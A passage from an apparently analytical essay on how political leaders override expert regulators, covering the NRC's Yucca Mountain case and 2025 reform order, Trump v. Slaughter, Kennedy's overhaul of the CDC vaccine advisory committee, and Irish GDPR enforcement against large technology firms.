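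NRC chairman Gregory Jaczko, a former aide to Reid, ordered the staff to stop reviewing the application that October. He said he was following the agency's budget request, which asked only for enough money to close the review. The inspector general found that he had acted within his authority but had not been open with his fellow commissioners. Judge Randolph of the D.C. Circuit later described a "systematic campaign of noncompliance" in which Jaczko had also told staff to remove key findings from their reports.

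South Carolina and Washington, which were storing nuclear waste that had nowhere else to go, asked the D.C. Circuit for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes officials perform a clear legal duty. The court waited a year to give Congress time to change the law. Congress did nothing, and the court, voting two to one in *In re Aiken County* (2013), ordered the NRC to resume the review.

The NRC had argued that it did not have enough money to finish the review, that Congress would probably not provide more, and that recent budgets showed Congress wanted the review to end. Judge Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, answered that Congress often funds long projects in stages, that an agency may not break a law because it guesses there will be no more money, and that a small budget does not repeal a statute. He added that the NRC could not refuse to follow the law because it disagreed with the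 policy. In a part of the opinion that no other judge joined, he distinguished between declining to punish private offenders, which the Constitution largely leaves to the president, and ignoring a law that requires the government itself to act. That distinction helps to explain why this suit succeeded while a suit to enforce the TikTok law is much less likely to.

The NRC had $11.1 million left. In its last budget request that assumed a full review, it had asked for $99.1 million for one year. At that rate, the remaining money would have lasted about six weeks. Chief Judge Garland dissented because he thought the court was ordering "a useless thing". The NRC had already dismantled the computer system for the case and reassigned the staff, so he expected it to spend the money unpacking its boxes and packing them up again. He also pointed out that the other commissioners had joined Jaczko in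 voting to suspend the proceedings for lack of funds.

Garland turned out to be wrong about the money, which NRC staff used to finish their safety evaluation by January 2015. They found that the design met the requirements for containing radiation after the site closed, but advised against allowing construction because the Department of Energy did not control the land and water rights. In 2016 they added a study of groundwater.

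But he was right that the order would not produce a decision. Before the NRC could issue a licence, it had to resolve 288 formal objections, and the parties had already named more than 100 expert witnesses for the first phase alone. Congress provided no money for those hearings in the decade after the ruling, even when the first Trump administration asked for some. Construction would have cost roughly another $50 billion. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), the NRC also abandoned three proposed rules on the security of a repository and of spent fuel in February 2026, citing changed priorities.

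The agency's specialists kept working on the Yucca Mountain evaluation until their chairman stopped them, and they completed it when a court made the agency pay for it. Like the EPA staff in Wood's study, they were willing to apply a law that their political leaders opposed, but they could not resist for long because the chairman directed their work and budget.

### The complaint that the NRC is too cautious

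Supporters of nuclear power make the opposite charge, that the specialists themselves have defeated the law. They argue that Congress wanted nuclear power as well as safety, so a regulator that allows almost nothing to be built frustrates Congress's intent as much as a careless one does. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, because they may face a public inquiry if they license an unsafe reactor but not if they prevent a safe one from being built.

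Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have some evidence on their side. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, according to President Trump's Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Of those authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. The NRC also bills applicants by the hour, so a slow review costs them more. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million preparing its design and application for approval. Joe Dominguez, who runs the country's largest operator of nuclear plants, complained of "answering silly questions, not the important ones," in NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

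Congress listened to these complaints. In 2019 it gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write licensing rules suited to new kinds of reactor, and the staff's first full draft ran to about 1,200 pages. In 2024 large majorities of both parties passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the NRC to work efficiently and not to limit nuclear energy "unnecessarily".

But licensing accounts for only part of the shortage of reactors. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) cites a count of only two plants approved since 1989, apparently leaving out licences that nobody used. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed fourteen reactors at eight sites, and power companies completed two of them. Cheap natural gas had made most of the others unattractive. The completed pair, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about four years to license and more than eleven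 to build, at a cost of over $30 billion. The NRC contributed to the building time and cost too, because its 2009 rule on aircraft impacts forced the designers to rework the reactor's outer shield. Critics therefore have a stronger case that the NRC adds to the cost of a project than that it explains why so few companies went ahead.

### The order of May 2025

Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to make facilitating nuclear power part of its mission, alongside safety. It requires a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months and on extending an existing reactor's life within 12 months, and it caps the fees the NRC may collect. It also orders staff reductions and a rewrite of all the agency's regulations.

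The order cites the ADVANCE Act as its authority but goes further than the act. Congress placed the instruction about efficiency within the NRC's existing duty to protect public health and safety, but the order quotes only the instruction. Congress also gave the NRC 25 months to make a final decision on one of the easier kinds of application, to build an approved design at a site that already has a reactor. The order allows 18 months for a reactor of any type.

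The dispute over radiation limits shows how far a political order can reach into a scientific question. The NRC assumes that the risk of cancer rises in direct proportion to the dose, with no safe threshold. With a commonly used estimate of 5 percent per sievert, the unit of radiation dose:

extra cancer deaths = 0.05 × dose per person in sieverts × number of people

If a million people each receive 0.0001 sieverts, a small fraction of what they receive from nature in a year, the formula predicts five cancer deaths, but the true number is zero if doses that small are harmless. No study could detect five extra deaths when about 200,000 of those people will die of cancer anyway, so scientists have to extrapolate from people who received larger doses. The order says the model lacks a sound scientific basis. In 2021 the NRC had rejected petitions that made much the same argument.

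In July 2026 the NRC proposed to abandon a related principle, which requires plants to keep radiation exposure as low as they reasonably can, even when it is already below the legal limit. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) reports that the principle is 50 years old and that other countries have adopted it. The NRC reopened the question because the president, who had already called the model flawed, had told it to. Serious scientists also doubt the model at low doses, and it is fair to question the cost of guarding against tiny risks.

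The agency has lost many of the people who would apply the new rules. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the departing staff were "the very senior, most experienced folks", as quoted in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. The American Nuclear Society reported a cut of about half to a programme that includes mock attacks to test guards at nuclear plants.

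Another order lets the Departments of Energy and Defense authorise reactors on federal land without a direct role for the NRC. The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's job of promoting nuclear power, so for these reactors the government has partly undone the 1974 split between promotion and regulation.

### Removal protection and Trump v. Slaughter

When Trump signed the orders, the White House said they would not remove any of the NRC's five commissioners. Three weeks later, in June 2025, he dismissed one of them, the Democrat Christopher Hanson. The White House explained that organisations are more effective when their leaders work toward the same goals. Hanson said the president had given no cause and had acted unlawfully.

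The 1974 act allows the president to dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress has given this kind of removal protection to the heads of many agencies so that they can make unpopular decisions without losing their jobs. It rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a case that arose after President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy. The Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid such dismissals.

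On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, another case about an FTC commissioner (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "Subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him" (quoted by Texas Standard). In his view, voters can hold the president responsible for what the government does only if the president can dismiss the people who do it. He named the Federal Reserve as an example of a body that does not necessarily exercise executive power (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

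The Court did not rule on the NRC, but the NRC issues licences and fines companies, which looks very much like executive power, so its commissioners' protection from dismissal is probably unenforceable. Previously, a president who found the commission too cautious had to wait for members' five-year terms to end. He can now dismiss a commissioner who votes against a licence, and the other members know this. Two of them had told senators in September 2025 that they feared dismissal.

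Removal protection would not have helped at Yucca Mountain, where the chairman did what the president wanted. It also did not make the NRC, the AEC's successor, strict in its early years. It mainly helps officials who want to apply a law against the president's wishes, whether or not they read the law correctly. The ruling leaves *In re Aiken County* intact, so a court can still order the NRC to perform a clear duty such as deciding on an application, but a judge would find it much harder to order commissioners to be careful enough.

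### The new rules in December 2026

The executive order set a deadline of 23 February 2026 for proposing the new rules and 23 November for completing them. The NRC missed the first. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports new reactors, said in September that the agency was only then "nearly done" with its proposals. The most important changes had reached these stages:

| Subject | Main change | Stage |
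|---|---|---|
| Advanced reactors | Applicants may show safety in ways suited to their design | Final, March 2026 |
| Test data | Applicants may reuse results from federal demonstration reactors | Final, autumn 2026 |
| Licensing hearings | Strict time limits and fewer documents to disclose | Final, applies to hearings announced from 3 December 2026 |
| Outside safety experts | The advisory committee on reactors reviews less | Takes effect 1 February 2027 unless serious objections arrive by 17 December |
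| Reactor licensing | A 553-page rewrite of the main regulations | Proposed July 2026 |
| Radiation | Plants need no longer minimise exposure below the limit | Proposed July 2026 |

It is unclear whether the NRC completed the last two by the November deadline, and doing so carefully would have been difficult. When Senator Patty Murray asked for more time for public comment on the radiation rule, the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh (2026), refused in a letter of 21 August, 94 days before the deadline. The NRC now has to send significant rules to the White House for review, which takes 70 days on average, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. A review of that length would have left the staff 24 days to answer the comments.

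The rule on outside experts brings modest savings, but it also narrows the role of a committee that Congress created in 1957 to check the regulator's work. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee will lose its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research and its power to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The NRC chose a fast procedure meant for uncontroversial changes. The committee's chairman supports the rule, and Nieh says it will concentrate the members' expertise on new and serious safety questions.

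Other evidence suggests that the NRC still listens to objections. After critics warned that the test-data rule might let the Departments of Energy and Defense decide what was safe, the NRC added a clause confirming that safety standards would not change. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that it also dropped a plan to restrict who may represent the public at hearings. At least one relaxation did not come from the order. A rule that exempts many routine decisions from environmental assessment took effect in April 2026, but the NRC had proposed it under Biden.

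The staff have also slowed at least one application that was on a fast track. Orano, a French company, wants to build a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee, and the NRC had agreed to a quick review because the plant resembled one it had studied before. In October 2026 the NRC told Orano that the two plants had less in common than expected and that it needed more information on the structural design, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026). It moved the review's completion date from April to June 2027. Orano had itself asked for more time and says the delay will not affect its plans, so this decision was much easier for the agency than refusing a reactor that the White House wanted would be.

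## Vaccine advice and the evidence on expert agencies

Full-time government engineers review American reactors, but vaccine policy has relied heavily on outside doctors and scientists who meet a few times a year to advise the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all of them and chose new advisers. The dispute that followed bears on whether experts make a law harder for unwilling officials to undo, a question political scientists have studied at many agencies.

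### What depends on the committee's votes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then recommends who should get it and at what age. Since 1964 the CDC has based its recommendations on the votes of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, whose members the health secretary appoints. The CDC's director can adopt or reject the committee's advice. States decide which vaccines children need to attend school.

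Congress tied several benefits to the committee's recommendations, so an FDA licence does not by itself make a vaccine free to patients. The federal judge Brian Murphy (2026) lists these benefits in detail in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Flu vaccines for older people are an exception, because Congress wrote their Medicare coverage into the statute, as Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* explains.

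| Programme | Role of the committee |
|---|---|
| Private health insurance | Most plans must cover the vaccines it recommends at no cost to the patient |
| Medicaid, for people on low incomes | Must provide approved vaccines that it recommends |
| Vaccines for Children | The health secretary must buy the vaccines on its list |
| Veterans' health care | Benefits include the vaccines on its adult schedule |
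| Medicare flu vaccines | None, because the statute itself provides the cover |

The secretary's own powers are vaguer. He may "assist" states in preventing communicable diseases and "advise" them on public health. A neighbouring section directs him to fund a campaign to raise vaccination rates at all ages.

### Kennedy's changes and the reasons he gave

Kennedy had publicly questioned vaccines for more than two decades, though he says he supports vaccine safety and does not oppose vaccines. On 27 May 2025 he ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children, without consulting the agency's vaccine advisory committee. On 9 June he dismissed the committee's 17 members, and two days later he announced the first replacements.

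He presented the dismissals as a way to restore public trust, calling the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell (2026), who quote him in *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*, point out that its members had disclosed their conflicts of interest in detail. Aaron Siri, a lawyer critical of vaccine policy, defends the change in *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*. He argues that the former members promoted vaccines with little regard for safety and that some of the new ones cared about both safety and effectiveness.

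The new committee voted in June 2025 against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September it replaced the routine recommendation for COVID vaccines with advice that each patient decide with a doctor. In December it voted 8 to 3 to do the same for the hepatitis B vaccine in newborns whose mothers test negative for the virus.

The largest change bypassed even the new committee. In January 2026 Jim O'Neill, then running the CDC, cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11. President Trump had ordered a comparison with other developed countries, and government lawyers later called the American schedule "a high outlier in the international community" (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026, *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*). O'Neill cited discussions with health officials in Japan, Germany and Denmark. The comparison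 was a reasonable place to start, since some countries with good public health do recommend fewer vaccines. But countries also differ in how common each disease is and how easily families can see a doctor, and the committee existed to weigh such differences.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical societies objected that the government had discarded both the experts and the method. Critics cited by AJMC (2026), a medical journal's news service, said one new member had claimed without evidence that COVID vaccines cause miscarriages. The academy published its own childhood schedule in August 2025. Kennedy responded the same day by warning that the federal vaccine injury law does not shield doctors from liability if their recommendations differ from the CDC's.

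Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, resigned under pressure in March 2025 and accused Kennedy of wanting his own views confirmed rather than tested. In August the White House dismissed Susan Monarez less than a month after she became the CDC's director. She told senators that Kennedy had demanded she agree in advance to approve the new committee's recommendations. Kennedy denied this and said she had admitted to him that she was not trustworthy. The head of the CDC's immunisation centre and other senior staff resigned in protest.

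### The ruling and the empty committee

The medical societies sued, and on 16 March 2026 Murphy provisionally blocked most of the changes. The government had argued that no court may review vaccine recommendations because they are entirely a matter for the agency. Murphy asked its lawyer whether that would still be true if the CDC decided measles was good for people and sponsored lunches where they could catch it, and the lawyer said it would. Murphy replied that a court could easily judge whether such a policy helped to prevent disease. He also held that Congress had required the CDC to at least consider the committee's advice before changing the schedule, because it had tied so many benefits to that advice.

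The societies could get into court much more easily than the opponents of the TikTok orders. The CDC had replaced one vaccine schedule with another, so the presumption against reviewing a refusal to enforce did not apply. The societies' members also had a concrete injury, because doctors had to spend unpaid time discussing vaccines they had previously given routinely.

Murphy also found that at most six of the committee's fifteen current members had any meaningful experience with vaccines. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires such committees to be "fairly balanced" in viewpoint and in the work they have to do. Recruiting members had usually taken about two years, but Kennedy had been in office for less than four months when he named his first members.

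Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management whom Kennedy had appointed, said he did not understand how a judge could assess the members' qualifications, according to The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*. The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, which Kennedy used to lead. Levi has a point, since judges are poorly placed to rank scientists, but Murphy relied on the committee's charter, which Kennedy had signed and which requires expertise in vaccines or immunisation. The government could have answered with evidence of each member's relevant work but gave Murphy only the short biographies on the committee's website.

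Siri suspects that the Justice Department was not really trying to win. He is right about the thin evidence but wrong that the department never asked for a faster appeal. It filed *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) in June, almost three months after the ruling.

Murphy suspended the January schedule, 13 appointments and every vote the new committee had taken. The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. At a hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron of the federal appeals court in Boston said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The court had not ruled by 10 November (The Vaccine Court, 2026, *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?*).

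The committee has not met since December 2025. It has cancelled three meetings and next plans to meet on 24 February 2027. The government says opponents would immediately go back to court over any new members. The societies' lawyer, Richard Hughes, has said the societies would challenge any committee that was not qualified and chosen by the proper process, which leaves Kennedy a lawful way to appoint one. The CDC published a call for nominations on 30 October, more than seven months after the ruling.

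Older recommendations still apply, so most familiar vaccines remain free, but new ones still need a committee vote before private insurers have to cover them. The FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over in August 2026, but insurers do not have to cover it until the committee votes. A 63-year-old man with asthma paid $40 for his dose, according to IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines*.

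A short delay in the vote can postpone the duty to cover a vaccine by a year. For most vaccines, that duty begins with the first insurance year that starts at least twelve months after the recommendation. If a plan runs from January to December, a recommendation in December 2026 would require coverage from January 2028, while one made at the February 2027 meeting would require it from January 2029. For COVID vaccines, however, Congress required coverage within 15 days.

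Murphy's remedy also blocked votes that nobody had challenged, including one on new products against respiratory syncytial virus, which can be dangerous for infants. Insurers appear to be covering these products anyway, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian. The insurers' trade association has promised that, until the end of 2027, its members will cover all the vaccines the committee recommends, but nobody can enforce that promise.

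Some states have tried to fill the gap. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance in September 2025 to issue their own vaccine advice, and several northeastern states began a similar collaboration. By December 2025, eight states required the insurers they regulate to cover more vaccines than federal law requires. Those rules do not apply to employers that pay for their workers' care directly, whose plans cover about two-thirds of people with insurance through a job. Some states also limit pharmacists to vaccines the committee has recommended. Florida's health officials, by contrast, announced that they would try to end vaccine requirements for schools.

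UA.News' *Three measles-related deaths reported in the US* says measles killed at least three people in the United States within a week in late 2026. The federal recommendation for the measles vaccine had not changed, so these deaths are weak evidence against the overhaul. Former committee members say a functioning committee could have considered earlier second doses in the affected areas.

Kennedy's supporters have their own example of a neglected law. A 1986 statute required a task force on making childhood vaccines safer, but the health department disbanded it in 1998. According to The Defender's *HHS Misses Deadline for Task Force Report on Safer Childhood Vaccines*, the department revived it in August 2025 after a lawyer sued. A year later, Trump gave it 90 days to propose changes, including separate vaccines for measles, mumps and rubella. It missed the 8 November deadline.

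The government's lawyer told Murphy that both sides "believe in vaccines" and that the aim was to get more people to take the widely accepted ones. That may be sincere, and the government published its reasons and accepted the suspension of the January schedule. But an official who merely disagreed with the old advisers would have had little reason to bypass the committee he had just chosen, or to leave it empty for so long. The record suggests opposition to much of the old schedule, though not necessarily to every vaccine. Murphy did not need to settle the question, because he could rule on the missing procedure and qualifications alone.

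### Whether specialists resist political direction

Kennedy changed the vaccine advice by replacing the advisers, and research on other agencies suggests that new leadership is usually the strongest means of control. In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), Wood and Richard Waterman extended the approach of Wood's clean air study to seven federal agencies, including the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They tested whether outputs such as inspections, penalties and lawsuits changed after a new appointment, budget, statute, reorganisation or signal from Congress.

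All seven agencies responded. Appointments had the most effect, and output at five of the agencies shifted soon after their leadership changed. The EPA's air pollution staff, who at first worked harder under hostile leaders in 1981, therefore look more like an exception than the rule. But Wood and Waterman, too, only counted the agencies' actions, and the counts do not show why the staff complied.

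For *What Motivates Bureaucrats?* (2000), Marissa Golden interviewed career officials who had served under Reagan at the EPA, the car safety agency, the food assistance service and the Justice Department's civil rights division. Most cooperated with leaders whose policies they disliked, because they believed an elected president was entitled to direct them. They argued inside the agency and then carried out the decision.

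The civil rights lawyers resisted most. Golden attributes this partly to their profession, which trains people to argue, and partly to a strong shared commitment to the division's mission. Engineers at the car safety agency were just as specialised but more compliant, so technical skill alone does not predict resistance well. Her evidence relies on people's accounts of their own past conduct, and they may have remembered themselves as more dutiful than they were. But it agrees with Kucinskas's finding of limited resistance during Trump's first term.

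Staff can also protect a law by applying it the same way everywhere. In *The Craft of Bureaucratic Neutrality* (2007), Gregory Huber studied the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects workplaces. Unions wanted the agency to be stricter, and many employers wanted it abolished. Huber used inspection records to test whether enforcement varied with local politics and found that it was largely uniform. He argues that the agency's leaders chose neutrality as a political strategy. Central rules limited inspectors' discretion, which made it hard for either side to accuse the agency of favouritism.

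This neutrality makes it hard for a local politician to get a supporter's factory excused. It is less useful against a hostile national leader, because staff used to following one set of central instructions will probably follow the next. Huber's agency also mostly checks compliance with written standards, whereas a body deciding whether newborns need a vaccine has no rule that settles the question.

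The FDA has relied more on its reputation, according to Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), which combines archival history with statistics on drug approvals. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Her refusal made the agency famous, and in 1962 Congress gave it the power to demand proof that a drug works.

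Carpenter argues that companies, doctors and politicians came to defer to the FDA because they believed it was competent and protected patients. That deference gave the agency more power than its statute or budget would suggest, since a politician who overruled it risked taking the blame for the next thalidomide. Concern for this reputation also restrains the agency's staff, because a visible mistake would damage it. But such concern can make them too cautious about new drugs and slow to admit that they were wrong to approve an old one. Critics similarly complain that the nuclear regulator is too cautious.

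Replacing career managers with political appointees tends to make programmes work less well. In *The Politics of Presidential Appointments* (2008), David Lewis compared hundreds of federal programmes using grades from the White House budget office under President George W. Bush. Programmes run by appointees scored lower on average than those run by career managers. The appointees often had more formal education and more varied experience, but career managers had worked in their agencies for longer, which was associated with better grades.

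Presidents may send appointees to programmes that are already in trouble, which would exaggerate the difference in grades. Lewis compared programmes with similar characteristics to allow for this, but he could not rule it out completely. The finding is more convincing because the grades came from Bush's own budget office, which had no obvious reason to mark down his appointees. Lewis also found that presidents weigh the loss of competence against the control they gain. Bednar's argument implies that this trade-off restrains only a president who wants the programme to work.

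### Why expertise is hard to overrule and easy to lose

An expert's main advantage is that outsiders cannot easily check the work. A health secretary can order a new vaccine schedule, but he needs people who can explain why a vaccine's place on it should change. If his scientists refuse, he must find others or proceed without any. *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, from the public health newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, argues that CDC scientists were not allowed to present their data to Kennedy's committee.

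The same difficulty helps the replacements once they are appointed, because most people cannot tell which of two groups of doctors has read the evidence correctly. Murphy could check the members' qualifications and whether the CDC had followed its procedures, but he did not decide who should get which vaccine. If Kennedy had taken two years and chosen vaccine specialists who shared his doubts, a court would have found it much harder to object.

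Professional standards give outsiders a partial check, because scientists in other institutions can recognise bad work and say so. This is why the academy's rival schedule had influence despite having no legal force. New members of a committee also do not inherit the reputation their predecessors earned. In a March 2026 poll cited in Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026), 77 percent of respondents trusted the academy, while only about four in ten were confident that Kennedy gave trustworthy information about public health.

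Specialists can also leave, and the best of them usually have other job offers. The threat of resignations may restrain a leader who needs their work, but not one who would be glad to see them go. Those who resign in protest are often the people most likely to have resisted if they had stayed. The departures from the CDC in August 2025 drew public attention to the dispute, but they also gave Kennedy vacancies to fill.

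Sean Gailmard and John Patty explain in *Slackers and Zealots* (2007) why officials acquire such skills in the first place. Much government expertise has little value elsewhere, so a rational official will only make the effort if it is likely to influence policy. A simplified version of their reasoning is that an official invests when

p × v > c

where p is the chance that superiors will act on the official's judgement, v is how much the official values the resulting policy, and c is the cost of learning. Suppose the cost is 10 and an official values better policy at 40. The official will study if the chance of being heard is above one in four. If a new leader cuts that chance to one in ten, the expected benefit falls to 4 and the official stops learning, even though the salary and the job are unchanged. An official who does not care about policy has a v of zero and never invests at all.

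In the model, a legislature can therefore get expertise only by giving some discretion to people with strong views. This partly supports Siri's complaint, because people who spend their careers on vaccines mostly believe in them, but it does not show that they misread the evidence. A secretary who removes them for their enthusiasm may find few equally skilled replacements who lack it. The model also predicts harm before anyone resigns, because staff who expect superiors to ignore them have less reason to keep their knowledge up to date.

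Freeman and Jacobs point out in *Structural Deregulation* that losing staff affects every law an agency administers, while repealing a rule affects only one law. For example, during Trump's first term the Interior Department moved most of the Washington posts of the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, to offices in the West. Of the 328 people affected, 41 moved and 287 retired or found other work. The department lost these staff without having to dismiss anyone or change any rule on mining or grazing.

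Hiring replacements restores an agency's staff numbers sooner than its expertise. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the two agriculture offices that had lost their specialists when the first Trump administration moved the offices. About two years after the move, both were back to roughly their former size, but their staff were much less experienced.

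Under the old procedure, recruiting members for the vaccine committee took about two years. Noel Brewer, one of the members Kennedy dismissed, says a new recommendation usually takes another 12 to 18 months. A committee rebuilt from nothing in that way would finish its first new recommendation after 36 to 42 months, when the next presidential election would be approaching. Because the committee is small, a new secretary could refill it faster, perhaps by inviting former members back.

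### When experts protect a law

The vaccine statutes gave the committee's votes legal force but let the secretary choose who voted. That arrangement protects a law only while the secretary wants good advice. The requirement for balance and the charter's requirement for relevant expertise helped, because Murphy could check whether they were met without judging the science. A bare instruction to consult "experts" would have given him much less to check.

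A hostile leader can replace 17 part-time advisers in a week, but cannot quickly replace thousands of inspectors and reviewers spread across many offices. This is a concern for AI laws because their enforcers may depend on a handful of technical specialists.

Experts protect a law best when the regulated companies need their decisions. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so the industry suffers if the agency loses its reviewers, and since 1992 companies have paid fees to help fund them. A polluter or a careless employer benefits from the loss of experts, because an inspectorate without specialists finds fewer violations. The vaccine committee is an intermediate case. When it stops issuing recommendations, manufacturers of new vaccines are harmed and want it to resume, but a secretary who wants fewer recommendations loses very little.

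## Europe: data protection in Ireland and the AI Act

Kennedy could remake American vaccine advice because, as secretary, he appointed the whole committee. No politician has that much control over most European Union law, because the EU leaves enforcement largely to authorities in its 27 member states. But one state can end up responsible for most of the important cases and be reluctant to pursue them. Critics say this happened in Ireland under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The newer AI Act also leaves most AI systems to the member states, but it makes the European Commission, the EU's executive, responsible for overseeing the most capable models.

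### Why the big privacy cases go to Dublin

Since May 2018, the GDPR has governed how organisations collect and use personal data. A serious violation can cost a company up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main European establishment. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, LinkedIn and TikTok have theirs in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads most of the big technology cases.

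Ireland attracted many of these companies with low corporate taxes, and a handful of American multinationals now pay a large share of those taxes. The government valued them enough to spend eight years contesting a European Commission order to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, a case it lost in 2024. Critics concluded that an Irish regulator would be slow to punish such companies. In May 2021 the European Parliament called for legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly. Two years later the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that other European authorities had overruled three-quarters of the Irish authority's decisions in major EU cases.

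Helen Dixon, who ran the Irish authority until 2024, disputed her critics' figures. She argued that the cases raised untested questions, that companies had a right to be heard at each stage, and that a hasty decision would fail in court. The government had also raised the authority's budget from about €2 million in 2014 to more than €23 million in 2022, which is evidence against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the authority weak. It revived that suspicion in 2025 by appointing Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta lobbyist, as one of the authority's three commissioners.

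One set of complaints allows a rough comparison of the French and Irish authorities. On the day the GDPR took effect, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained about Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. France's authority fined Google €50 million within eight months, while the Irish authority took 55 months to decide the Facebook complaint. The French could act alone because Google's Irish office did not yet control the data in question, whereas the Irish, as lead authority, had to consult every other authority concerned. But the Irish authority took 40 months to circulate the draft decision that starts this consultation, so most of the delay arose in Dublin before the consultation began.

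### The Facebook advertising case

A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as the person's consent or the need to perform a contract. Just before the GDPR took effect, Facebook (now Meta) rewrote its terms to make personalised advertising part of its contract with users, instead of asking for their consent. In its draft decision of October 2021, the Irish authority accepted that the company could in principle rely on a contract. It found only that the company had not explained this clearly enough, and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million.

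Other authorities then had four weeks to object. Ten of the 47 concerned (Germany has several) rejected the contract argument, and others wanted a higher fine. If a lead authority does not accept such objections, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where each country has one vote. The Board has one month, or two in a complex case, to reach a two-thirds majority. After that, a simple majority is enough. Its decision binds the lead authority.

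In December 2022 the Board held that Meta could not rely on the contract, and told the Irish authority to record the additional breach and raise the fine. The authority did so within the month, fining Meta €210 million over Facebook, roughly six times the top of its proposed range, and €180 million over Instagram. But it refused the Board's instruction to open a new investigation into Meta's use of sensitive data, and sued the Board for exceeding its powers. The EU's General Court ruled for the Board in January 2025.

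This record looks more like honest disagreement than sabotage. The Irish authority published its reasoning, imposed the penalty it had argued against, and took the remaining dispute to court. Its reading of the law was probably wrong, since the EU's highest court interpreted the contract basis narrowly in a separate case in 2023. The 40 months it took to produce a draft are harder to explain as honest disagreement.

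After the higher fine, Meta switched to another legal basis that did not require consent. The data protection authority in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, used an emergency procedure to ban the practice there. In October 2023 the Board ordered Ireland to extend the ban across Europe. Meta started asking users to choose between personalised advertising and a paid subscription only after that order.

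The table counts the months from the complaint or the start of the inquiry to the final decision.

| Case | Decision | Months | Irish proposal | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach | December 2020 | 23 | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, unclear privacy notices | August 2021 | 32 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, advertising | December 2022 | 55 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
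| Meta, data transfers to the United States | May 2023 | 32 | No fine | €1.2 billion |
| LinkedIn, advertising | October 2024 | 74 | No objections | €310 million |
| TikTok, data transfers to China | April 2025 | 43 | No objections | €530 million |

In the case about transfers to the United States, the Irish authority thought an order to stop them was enough. The Board insisted on a fine and told it to start from between 20 and 100 percent of the legal maximum. Meta's worldwide turnover was about $117 billion in 2022:

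maximum = 0.04 × $117 billion ≈ $4.7 billion

20 percent of the maximum ≈ $0.9 billion

The final fine of about $1.3 billion was the largest under the GDPR at the time, but it was near the bottom of that range.

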